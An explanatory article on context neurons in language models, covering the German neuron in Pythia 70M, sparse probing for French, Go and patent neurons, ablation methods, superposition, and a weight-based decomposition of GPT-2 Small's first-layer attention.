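# Context neurons in language models and how they gate later computation

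## Neurons, layers and the methods used to test them

In Pythia 70M, one of EleutherAI's smallest Pythia language models, neuron 669 in layer 3 is active when the text is German. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found that later layers recognise and continue common German word fragments only while this neuron is active.

Neuron 669 is a context neuron, which means its activation tracks a property of the surrounding text, such as its language or genre, on most tokens of that text. A claim about such a neuron may be that it detects the context, that the model depends on it, or that it controls whether some later computation runs. Knowing what a neuron takes as input and where its output goes helps explain why each claim needs different evidence.

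### How a transformer processes text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A long German word may be split into several tokens, so the next token in German text often continues a word that has already started.

The models studied here are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything earlier components have added, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express as an equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Layer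 5 can still read a signal from layer 3, for example, unless something in between has added its opposite.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, also called the MLP. Attention assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position. The MLP applies the same function at every position separately, so its neurons can respond to the language of a whole passage only if attention has already brought in evidence from other tokens. In the Pythia models, the two parts run in parallel (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*), so a neuron in layer 3 has to get this evidence from attention in earlier layers.

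After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### What a single neuron computes

A feed-forward neuron does two things, a read and a write. In the form that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, use for GPT-2 and Pythia, the read is

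a = σ(r · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream at the current position, which the model rescales beforehand. The read weights r fix the direction in the stream to which the neuron responds, and the bias b shifts the point at which it starts to respond. The nonlinearity σ is a function called GeLU, which returns almost zero for clearly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small case without a bias. With read weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 0.666, and since it is positive, a simpler nonlinearity that only cuts off negative values passes it on as it is. (Many newer models use neurons with a separate multiplicative gate, which changes this formula.)

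The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is its vector of write weights. This addition can affect the prediction by two routes.

The first path runs straight to the output. If u is a token's vocabulary vector, then, ignoring the final rescaling, the write changes that token's logit by a × (w · u). This is the neuron's direct effect, which researchers can estimate from the weights alone. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this for a neuron in a 66-billion-parameter model that responds to the word "weather". Its write promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather".

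The second route passes through later layers. The neuron changes the input sum of a later neuron with read weights r′ by a × (w · r′). Depending on the later neuron's other inputs, this change may push it over its threshold on one token but not on the next. The first neuron's indirect effect is all of its influence that reaches the output through later attention or feed-forward layers, and any gating is part of this effect.

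### Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives input features some reason to align with single neurons, but often they do not. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons in early layers, each active on a large set of unrelated word sequences. The neurons that tracked broader contexts, such as Python code, were mostly in the middle layers and looked monosemantic. The researchers did not claim this with certainty, because a neuron might also respond to something nobody has tested.

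The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or, more generally, dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small artificial networks. One network had five features and only two dimensions. When each feature occurred rarely, training arranged the feature directions like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also shows up at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours.

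That false reading is called interference. A negative bias can filter out 0.31, but if the features on both sides of a third are active at once, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and may get past it. The arrangement is worthwhile only when features are rarely active together in this way. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features. The idea is still unproven for real language models, and Barez and colleagues list it among the field's working hypotheses.

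Superposition is one possible reason why a model might gate computation on context. N-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) are numerous and individually rare, so their detectors are likely candidates for superposition, which can make them respond to the wrong text. Quirke and colleagues speculate that tying the German detectors to a German signal prevents these accidental responses on other text. The German signal is active on most tokens in a German document, so in superposition it would constantly interfere with the features sharing its neurons. That may favour giving it a neuron of its own, though a model can also spread such a signal over many neurons, in which case it is called a context feature.

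### Loss, F1 and ablation

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. At p = 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and at p = 0.4 it is 0.92. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69. Published figures are averages over many tokens, which can obscure a large effect on a few of them. If removing a neuron halves the probability of one token in twenty and doesn't affect the others, the average loss rises by only 0.035.

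The F1 score measures how well a neuron's activation separates one kind of text from another. A sparse probe, in its simplest form, sets a threshold on one neuron and labels every token above it as German. Suppose that 90 of 100 German tokens lie above the threshold, and 30 of 100 English ones. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are German, 90 out of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of German tokens that the neuron catches, 0.9. F1 is their harmonic mean:

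F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) = 0.82

An F1 score depends on the mix of languages in the sample. On a sample that is half German, a rule that calls everything German already scores 0.67. With 900 English tokens instead of 100 and the same error rates, precision falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.39. Quirke and colleagues used equal amounts of German and English and scored their probes on held-out examples. Precision and recall are also more informative separately than combined. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests a polysemantic neuron or a broader feature than the one probed for, while high precision with low recall suggests a narrower one, such as French nouns instead of French.

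Researchers ablate a neuron by fixing its activation at some value while the rest of the model runs as usual, then measuring how much the loss rises. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some reference text. Neither method removes the neuron, because later layers still receive the fixed value, and zero has no special meaning in a model, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

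In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To see how much damage is due to deletion, they searched for the constant replacement value that raised the loss least. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, this constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation for the median component. Most of the damage measured with zero and mean ablation on this task therefore came from the replacement value. They tested attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the proportions may differ for single neurons, but the same problem applies.

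For a context neuron the choice matters in a very concrete way. Imagine one that averages 3 on German and 0.2 on English:

- Fixing it at 3 while the model reads German leaves the language signal in place and removes only the variation from token to token. The loss may hardly move, however important the neuron is.
- Fixing it at 0.2 gives later layers the value they would normally read on English text.
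- Fixing it at zero comes to nearly the same thing here. If the English average were 1, however, zero might be a value that the neuron seldom takes in either language, and later layers could respond to it in ways that training never shaped.

Quirke and colleagues fixed the German neuron at its average activation on English text. Their results on German text therefore combine the effects of lost German information and a false English signal. This method suits the question of what the signal switches on or off, but it is a less clean measure of how much information the neuron holds.

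### Detection, necessity and gating

Observation alone is enough to test the claim that a neuron detects German. The neuron's activation has to separate German from other text on examples that were not used to find it. The other text should include Dutch or French as well as English, because a comparison with English alone cannot distinguish a German detector from a detector of any non-English text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such evidence on the lowest of three rungs, association. It can show that a property is readable from an activation, but not whether the model uses that property. In Pythia 70M, for example, Quirke and colleagues found accurate German neurons whose ablation made no noticeable difference to the loss.

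To show that a neuron is necessary, researchers ablate it and check that the model gets worse at the text in question. Removing almost any component does some harm, so the damage must be compared with a baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared removing the components that matter for a task with removing the same number of random components of the same type, then tested whether the damage was specific to the task. For attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the damage was largely not specific, since removing the components found for one task hurt another about as much. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. For the German neuron, the equivalent checks are to ablate other neurons for comparison and to measure how ablating the German neuron affects the loss on English text. A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because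 other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution.

Gating is about the joint effect of two signals. For example, a later neuron might receive 1 from an n-gram and 1 from an active context neuron, with a bias of −1 and an output of zero for any negative sum. This neuron outputs 1 only when both signals are present, whereas a logit that adds the same two contributions increases with either one alone.

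| N-gram present | Context neuron active | Gated neuron | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 2 |

Switching off the context neuron in the last row lowers the value by exactly 1 in both columns, so an ablation on German n-grams cannot distinguish a gate from plain addition. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these two arrangements AND gates and ADDER gates, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) confirms that tests which corrupt a working component detect both. The other rows show the difference. With a gate, the n-gram's effect is 1 when the context neuron is active and 0 when it is not, whereas with plain addition it is 1 either way. A bias of −0.5 would give a partial gate, with effects of 1 and 0.5. Evidence for gating therefore requires varying both signals and finding that the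 effect of one depends on the state of the other.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models choose between equally valid numbers, ran a test of this form on whole feed-forward layers. Leaving the output of layer 34 free, instead of fixing it, raised the effect under study by 0.011 when layer 35 was also free and lowered it by 0.012 when layer 35 was fixed. Layer 34's contribution therefore depended on whether layer 35 was fixed, but the test could not trace this dependence to particular neurons.

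Loss is a poor scale for such comparisons. With only two candidate tokens, adding 2 to the correct token's logit lowers the loss by 0.57 if the two logits start equal, but by only 0.11 if the correct token is already ahead by 2. Effects that simply add in the logits can therefore look like an interaction when measured in loss, so it is safer to test for gating by measuring the later neuron's activation or the logits.

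## French, Go code and patent neurons in the Pythia models

Researchers found single units that track context or tone well before they had tests for gating. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and carry a running memory, on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. One memory cell turned on inside quotation marks and kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. The evidence was the cell's activation, so it supported only a claim about detection. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with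 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all the units together. They also intervened on this unit. When they held it at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews of the matching tone, though the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found a transformer neuron that appears to fire precisely on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case characters. The neuron raises the probability of more such strings and lowers that of common English words. Its whole effect is direct, because the model has only one layer and the neuron has no later layer to influence.

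### Searching with sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons systematically in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to size. The text came from The Pile, a large collection drawn from many sources. The smallest model has six layers and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers and 524,288 neurons. The researchers used the first release of the models, which EleutherAI has since updated, so a neuron's number in their results may not refer to the same neuron in the current version.

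They probed for more than 100 properties of text. Three of their datasets concern context:

| Property | Text | Sequences | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl) | 28,084 | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish |
| Programming language | Source files from GitHub | 5,397 | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML |
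| Data source | Excerpts from nine parts of The Pile | 8,413 | arXiv, Enron emails, FreeLaw, GitHub, Hacker News, PubMed abstracts, Stack Exchange, US patents, Wikipedia |

Each class became a yes-or-no question, such as French or not French, and the answer was yes for about one sequence in nine. A rule that always answers yes would have an F1 score of only 0.2.

The labels have weaknesses. All the French in Europarl comes from parliamentary proceedings, so a neuron that responds to French political speech would look like a French neuron. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have picked up style or topic. For the code, they used a software package to identify the programming language and kept only the files where its confidence exceeded 90 percent. They ignored the first 50 tokens of each sequence because source files often open with licence text. HTML and XML files also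 contain a lot of ordinary prose after the opening, and the probes were least accurate on these two.

A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons from one layer. If k is more than one, it multiplies each activation by a coefficient and applies its threshold to the sum. A probe with thousands of neurons can sometimes compute an answer that the model never computes. A probe with one neuron is unlikely to do this, and its result points to a specific place in the model.

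Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains almost 34 million possible pairs, and the number of combinations grows steeply with k. The simplest method that Gurnee and colleagues tried ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on the two classes. The most elaborate one searches for the provably best combination, but it often reached its one-minute time limit. Averaged over all properties and models, the best layer gave a single-neuron F1 score of 0.832 with the simple ranking and 0.831 with the elaborate search. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.902. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.573 with one neuron and 0.755 with eight. Many neurons therefore carry some information about a property without having any special role in representing it.

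A passage's language is a property of many tokens, and nobody knows in advance which of them a language neuron will fire on. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over the sequence and used the averages as the probe's input. Averaging loses the pattern within the sequence. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.6 on every French token, while another has an activation of 3 on French nouns and zero elsewhere. If nouns make up a fifth of the tokens, both neurons average 0.6, and the probe cannot distinguish a French neuron from a French noun neuron. To address this, the researchers then recorded the activation of each neuron they had found on a token-by-token basis.

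### What the three neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues' main examples are a neuron for French, one for the programming language Go and one for documents from the US Patent Office. Each is active almost only in its own context, and the researchers show 21 more neurons of this type. The patent neuron must respond to something other than language, such as genre or subject, because US patents are in English, like much other text. Neurons that identify a text's source could also help a model detect whether an input comes from its training data or from a test. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a minimal precursor of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

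The Go neuron (1B.L6.N3108) is number 3108 in layer 6 of the model with 1 billion parameters. To see what it might be for, the researchers compared its activation on each token across contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", and the token's starting vector is the same in all of them. The neuron activates on "return" only if the code is Go.

One role of context neurons may therefore be to disambiguate tokens, or separate uses of a token that are identical at the input. This helps with prediction because the same keyword has different continuations in different languages. For example, Go functions often return an error value along with their result, so "return nil, err" is common in Go but would make little sense in C.

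In Go code, the residual stream after layer 6 contains neuron 3108's output as well as the vector for "return", so a later neuron that reads both could respond to the combination "return in Go". Some neurons represent such a combination by themselves. Elhage and colleagues found three early-layer neurons in their larger models for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fires on the English word. Others represent the character "<" in Python, in web markup or in chat logs. The Go neuron, by contrast, supplies only the context, and any combining with the token happens in later layers.

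The Go neuron may simply raise the logits of typical Go tokens, with no later layer combining its output with other information. Its activation on "return" would be the same whether or not a later layer did so, so researchers have to follow the signal into later layers, as they did for the German neuron in Pythia 70M.

### What happened when the neurons were set to zero

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these neurons by fixing one neuron at zero on every token of every sequence. In the 70M model, this raised the loss on French sequences by 8 percent on average, a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288. If the loss started at 3, for example, it would rise by 0.24, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.79.

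Fixing the neuron at zero hardly changed the loss in other contexts. This was to be expected from the activations alone, because the neuron is almost inactive outside French, so the result adds little evidence that the neuron has a specific role. Ablating other neurons that are just as active on French would be a more demanding comparison. The 8 percent also includes the effect of a false signal, because fixing the neuron at zero on French text gives it a value close to its usual one on other languages.

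In the 6.9B model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. This may not have been a French neuron, since Gurnee and colleagues do not name the context, and the additional neurons they show from the 6.9B model all identify a text's source. They quite possibly compared a French neuron in the small model with a patent neuron in the large one.

### Why a single neuron might matter less in a larger model

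If the two figures are comparable, the effect is 40 times smaller in the larger model. This could be because the 6.9B model has about 43 times as many neurons, since 8 percent divided by 43 is 0.19 percent. But the close match is probably a coincidence, because neurons don't contribute equally. Also, a single layer of the 6.9B model has only eight times as many neurons as a layer of the 70M model, so comparing layers would predict an effect of 1 percent.

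Redundancy is another possible explanation. If several neurons carry the information that a text is French, later layers can still read it when one of them is missing. Two later studies of other kinds of neurons show how misleading it can be to ablate redundant neurons one at a time. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) examines a set of four critical neurons in each of two Llama 3.2 models. Silencing one, two or three of them did mild damage, but silencing all four raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as much as five to six orders of magnitude.

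*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports one group of neurons with redundancy and one without, using KL divergence to measure how far a model's predictions have moved. In a group of six neurons associated with "an" before a vowel, removing any one neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular pair brought it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well brought it to 2.20. In a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The amount of redundancy around a context neuron in Pythia therefore needs to be measured in each case.

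Sparse probing is poorly suited to measuring redundancy among neurons. A second neuron that repeats the first adds nothing to a classifier, so a method that looks for the fewest neurons tends to leave it out. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Finding all the important neurons would require removing those already found and repeating the search.

Larger models may also divide a context into finer features. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model and, in a larger one, several neurons that each responded to a particular hexadecimal character. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a similar division for words in capital letters, with a larger model representing abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet separately. If a large model had separate neurons for French legal prose and French conversation, ablating one of them would worsen its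 predictions on only some French text, and the average effect across all French text would be small.

The probing results do not clearly support the idea that context neurons split as models grow, though. In larger models, fewer neurons were enough to identify programming languages, and some contexts had a well-matched neuron only in the larger models. For these contexts, the signal became more concentrated with size, whereas splitting would have spread it across more neurons.

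A neuron can track a property without contributing much to the model's use of it. The researchers saw hints of this with neurons that respond to facts about people, such as gender or occupation. Ablating these neurons one at a time had only a 0.2 percent effect on how well the model classified people by the same facts. They suggested that the neurons might be redundant, or that the model had already computed the fact earlier and the neurons merely responded to it. The small effect is consistent with both explanations.

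Further ablations could separate most of these explanations:

- If neurons are redundant, ablating several French neurons together should do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects.
- If each neuron simply has a smaller share of the work, the joint damage should be close to that sum.
- If the feature has split, each neuron should do clear damage on its own kind of French, and it should have low recall on French as a whole.

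Gurnee and colleagues report average effects for one neuron at a time, so we can't use their results to distinguish between these possibilities. The 0.2 percent average may also reflect a substantial effect on a few tokens. This is likely if the neuron mainly disambiguates tokens, since most tokens aren't ambiguous.

The researchers expected their basic insights to carry over to the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4, although all seven of their models belong to one family and share the same training data. The fall from 8 to 0.2 percent is a reason to judge that expectation separately for detection and necessity. Larger models may well contain neurons that separate contexts cleanly, but that doesn't make any one of them important. Later studies of larger multilingual models mostly ablate whole sets of neurons.

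### Why a context might get its own neuron

Gurnee and colleagues had expected contexts to be good candidates for dedicated neurons. Their reasons have to do with the kinds of interference that arise when features share neurons. Consider two features, A and B, whose directions have a dot product of 0.31, like neighbours in the pentagon arrangement. A reading along A's direction gives:

| Features present | Reading for A | Desired answer |
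|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.31 | absent |
| A only | 1 | present |
| A and B | 1.31 | present, at the same strength |

A negative bias is enough to separate 0.31 from 1. Treating 1 and 1.31 as the same is much harder, because GeLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. Superposition therefore causes fewer problems for features that never occur together than for features that do.

Rarity also helps, because as features become rarer, the more harmful case, in which two are present together, becomes rare much faster than the case in which only one is. If two independent features are each present with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), and both with probability p². At p = 0.001, exactly one is present about once in 500 tokens, and both are present once in a million.

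N-grams are especially well suited to sharing neurons. Only one trigram can end at a given token, so two trigrams are never present at once, and a model can represent many of them with the same neurons. French, however, is present throughout a document, alongside every phrase and topic in it.

Contexts also tend to have blurred boundaries. The phrase "social security" is either present or absent, and a neuron can detect it from two tokens, whereas evidence that a text is French may come from many small clues, which the model may combine into something like a probability. In superposition, a weak signal of 0.3 for "possibly French" would be almost impossible to distinguish from interference of 0.31. Since knowing the language helps with so many tokens, avoiding these errors could justify dedicating a whole neuron to it.

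This argument explains why a context might dominate a neuron, but it is less convincing as a reason for the neuron to respond to nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The two kinds of text almost never mix, so later layers could use the context to distinguish the two features. By the same logic, a French neuron could also detect something that occurs only in Go code. The researchers accept that even important features may share a neuron with rare ones that seldom occur alongside them.

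### Why monosemanticity is hard to prove

This kind of sharing is difficult to rule out, and the context neurons don't quite fit their labels. Many of the code neurons do not fire inside comments, which programmers write in ordinary prose. The French neuron fires on French names in non-French text, and on other tokens strongly linked to France.

Gurnee and colleagues see these exceptions as confirming the neurons' main role, which seems reasonable. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes neurons in GPT-2 Small that add up evidence from nearby tokens, and a neuron like that could respond to one strong clue, such as a French name. But whether the neuron responds only to French depends on whether a French surname in an English sentence counts as French, and the model's categories may differ from the researchers' labels. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues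 probed for athletes by sport, they found a neuron for ice hockey players that looked more like a neuron for Canada.

A neuron can score highly on a probe for one feature and still respond to others. One neuron identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The probe had compared paper titles with randomly chosen other tokens, which included too few section titles to affect the score much.

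Even rarer triggers may not appear in the data. Suppose the French neuron also responds to something that occurs once in 100 million tokens. The Europarl dataset has about 14 million tokens, so it would have roughly a 13 percent chance of containing the trigger. The chance would be lower for a chemical formula, since few come up in parliamentary debates.

Collecting more text can also make a neuron's strongest activations misleading. On 300 million tokens, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70M model responded to many unrelated phrases. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who saw only those 20 would probably think the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues had judged neurons by their strongest examples, and later added a caveat to their paper that such examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires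 strongly. They had become less hopeful that this indicates much about its weaker activations.

Gurnee and colleagues recorded their context neurons' activations on every token, which includes weaker activations but still hides rare triggers in the averages. They recommend checking the strongest activations by hand in kinds of text where little French is expected, but this can only find triggers where someone thought to look. Ablation can also miss rare triggers, because much worse predictions on one rare kind of text would barely change the average loss on non-French text.

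## How GPT-2 Small computes its context neurons from the surrounding text

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson used the weights of GPT-2 Small to calculate how much each token in the vocabulary raises or lowers a first-layer neuron's input when that token appears somewhere in the preceding text. The calculation needs one sample text to fix a few constants, whereas probing, which found the French, Go and patent neurons in Pythia, needs labelled examples of every context. The calculation also explains how a neuron that works on one position at a time can respond to a whole passage.

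### Splitting attention into position and content

The first layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, each with its own parameters. Each head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including the current one. The attention score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the head uses to take a weighted average of output vectors, one from each position.

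In the first layer, the stream at each position holds only a vector for the token plus a vector for the position, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) sets out in its own study of this layer. The attention score is therefore roughly the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the position. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, this sum becomes a product:

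weight on position i = pos_i × content(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j × content(x_j)

Here x_i is the token at position i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions up to the current one. The factor content(x_i) measures how strongly the head weights that token, regardless of its position. The factors pos_i sum to one and make up the positional kernel, the weights the head would produce if every token in the text were the same. Both factors also depend on the current token, but the kernel's general shape hardly changes with it.

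The split is approximate because LayerNorm rescales the vector at each position to a standard length before the model computes the keys, and the original length depends on the token and the position together. Gibson replaced that length with estimates that treat the two separately. This works because the token vectors are nearly at right angles to the position vectors, whose lengths change only slowly from one position to the next.

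Gibson checked the estimates by comparing the approximate attention weights with the true ones on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The total variation distance between the two sets of weights, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, was typically about 0.05. This means the approximation typically puts about 5 percent of the attention in the wrong places.

The first layer contains three kinds of positional kernel. Slowly decaying kernels spread attention over many recent tokens, local kernels concentrate it on the last few, and uniform kernels spread it about equally over the whole text. The kernel alone doesn't determine what a head does, because a strong preference for certain tokens can override it. Gibson's earlier post, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, sorts the 12 heads by the two factors together:

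| Heads | Where they attend | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mainly the last 5 tokens | Detecting known n-grams |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Recent tokens, with weights that decay over about 50 tokens | Summarising the context |
| 1, 5 | Almost entirely earlier copies of the current token | Detecting repetition |
| 11 | Much like the six context heads | Uncertain |

### Why the denominator is nearly constant

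The denominator includes every token so far, so the weight on "colour" also depends on the other tokens. If the denominator were constant, each token would contribute a fixed amount, and the head's output would be the sum of these contributions.

For the six context heads, this is nearly true. The kernel's factors sum to one, so the denominator is a weighted average of the content factors in the text, and an average over many tokens doesn't vary much. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, its variance would be

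Var(denominator) = Var(content) × Σ_j pos_j²

If a head spreads its attention evenly over m tokens, the sum of squares is m × (1/m)², or 1/m. If the content factor has a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.07 when the head averages over 50 tokens and 0.22 when it averages over 5.

A broad kernel alone does not keep a head's denominator stable, because Var(content) is larger when the head weights some tokens much more than others. Heads 6 and 9 have very similar kernels, but head 6 gives keywords more weight than common words, while head 9 weights tokens fairly evenly, so head 6's denominator fluctuates more.

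Words in real text are not independent, and the argument covers only the fluctuation within one kind of text. Two kinds of text could each have a stable denominator but at different values. Gibson therefore measured the denominators on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, at the middle of the model's 1,024-token window and with "the" as the current token. The denominators for each of the six heads clustered around a common value. They varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, whose attention depends on stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Programming texts, which have an unusual share of stop words, were outliers for heads 6 and 8.

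This agreement between texts may not require special training. According to the earlier post, even random content factors would average out to about the same value in different contexts.

The typical denominators depend on which tokens are common in real text, so the weights alone are not enough to calculate them. Gibson took them from a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words and used the same six values for every other text.

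### Adding up the contributions

When head h attends to token t, it adds a vector v_h(t) to the stream, multiplied by the attention weight. A neuron with read weights r_j receives r_j · v_h(t) from this vector, again multiplied by the attention weight. The six heads have such similar kernels that Gibson replaced them with one shared kernel, their median. All the remaining factors depend only on the token, so they combine into one number for each token and neuron:

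input to neuron j from the six heads ≈ Σ_i pos_i × c_j(x_i)

c_j(t) = Σ_h content_h(t) × (r_j · v_h(t)) / (D_h × s)

The symbols have these meanings:

- pos_i is the shared kernel's weight on position i, and x_i is the token there. The first sum runs over all positions up to the current one.
- c_j(t) is the contribution of token t to neuron j.
- h runs over heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10.
- content_h(t) is head h's preference for token t.
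- D_h is head h's denominator on the calibration text.
- s is the length by which LayerNorm divides the stream before the feed-forward layer. It varies little enough for Gibson to treat it as a constant.

Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. The constants apply to the middle of the window when the current token is "the". The neuron's full input also includes its bias and contributions from the current token and the other six heads.

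Neuron 704, which is active on Commonwealth English, makes a good example. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that "colour" contributes 8, "labour" 6 and "program" −7, and that all other tokens contribute nothing. Passages A and B contain the same three words in opposite orders, and more recent words have larger weights:

| Token | Contribution | Weight in A | Product in A | Weight in B | Product in B |
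|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 8 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| labour | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| program | −7 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Total | | | 0.29 | | −0.01 |

In passage A, "colour" is the most recent of the three words, and together they raise the neuron's input by 0.29. In passage B, the most recent word is "program", which cancels the effect of the two British spellings.

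*positional kernels of attention heads*, a post by Gibson, compares this to Naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. But the attention weights sum to one, so the result is an average, whereas the total in Naive Bayes grows with the length of the text. If one token in ten contributes 7 and the rest contribute nothing, the average is about 0.7 whether the text has 200 tokens or 1,000. The neuron therefore measures how dense the British evidence has been recently.

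The signal is weaker for roughly the first 50 to 100 tokens of a text, because the six heads put a lot of their attention on the marker that opens it. If half the attention goes to the marker, an average of 0.7 over the words falls to 0.35, ignoring any contribution from the marker itself.

The sum also limits which contexts a first-layer neuron can detect, because it reflects how far back each token is but not which words belong together. Two passages with the same words in a different order will produce similar sums, so the neuron can detect a language, topic or style only if it affects which tokens appear. Local heads can add information about short phrases, but only from the last few positions.

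### Which neurons the method finds

Gibson calculated how much each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary contributes to each of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer, then kept the neurons whose 20th largest contribution, ignoring sign, was above a threshold. Requiring 20 large contributions excludes neurons that respond strongly to only a few tokens. Gibson chose the threshold so that at least 100 neurons would pass.

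The tokens that raise neuron 704 most include "British", "London", "favour" and "NHS". Those that lower it most include "program", "favor", "Texas" and "GOP". The fragment "recogn" also raises it strongly, probably because the American "recognize" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, while "recognise" splits into "recogn" and an ending. The neuron combines evidence about spelling with evidence about places and institutions. In an article about London with American spelling, the place name would raise the neuron and the spelling would lower it.

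Gibson compared the approximation with the model's real values for four other neurons:

| Neuron | Context | Some of the tokens that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | Astronomy | universe, Jupiter, telescope |
| 1710 | Religious text | (not in the published lists) |
| 300 | British English | the same as for neuron 704 |
| 1498 | Code | import, struct, Java |

Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find a neuron without seeing an example of its context.

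The earlier post reports that neurons 300 and 704 respond to the same evidence but write in opposite directions, and suggests that they may partly cancel to keep their total output from getting too large. If they do, ablating only one would leave the other unopposed, which could have a quite different effect from ablating both.

The method also covers tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text. For some neurons, the largest contributions came from "glitch tokens", fragments that hardly look like words. But the ranking includes only what individual tokens contribute through the six heads, so it would omit a trigger that works through a local head or the current token itself.

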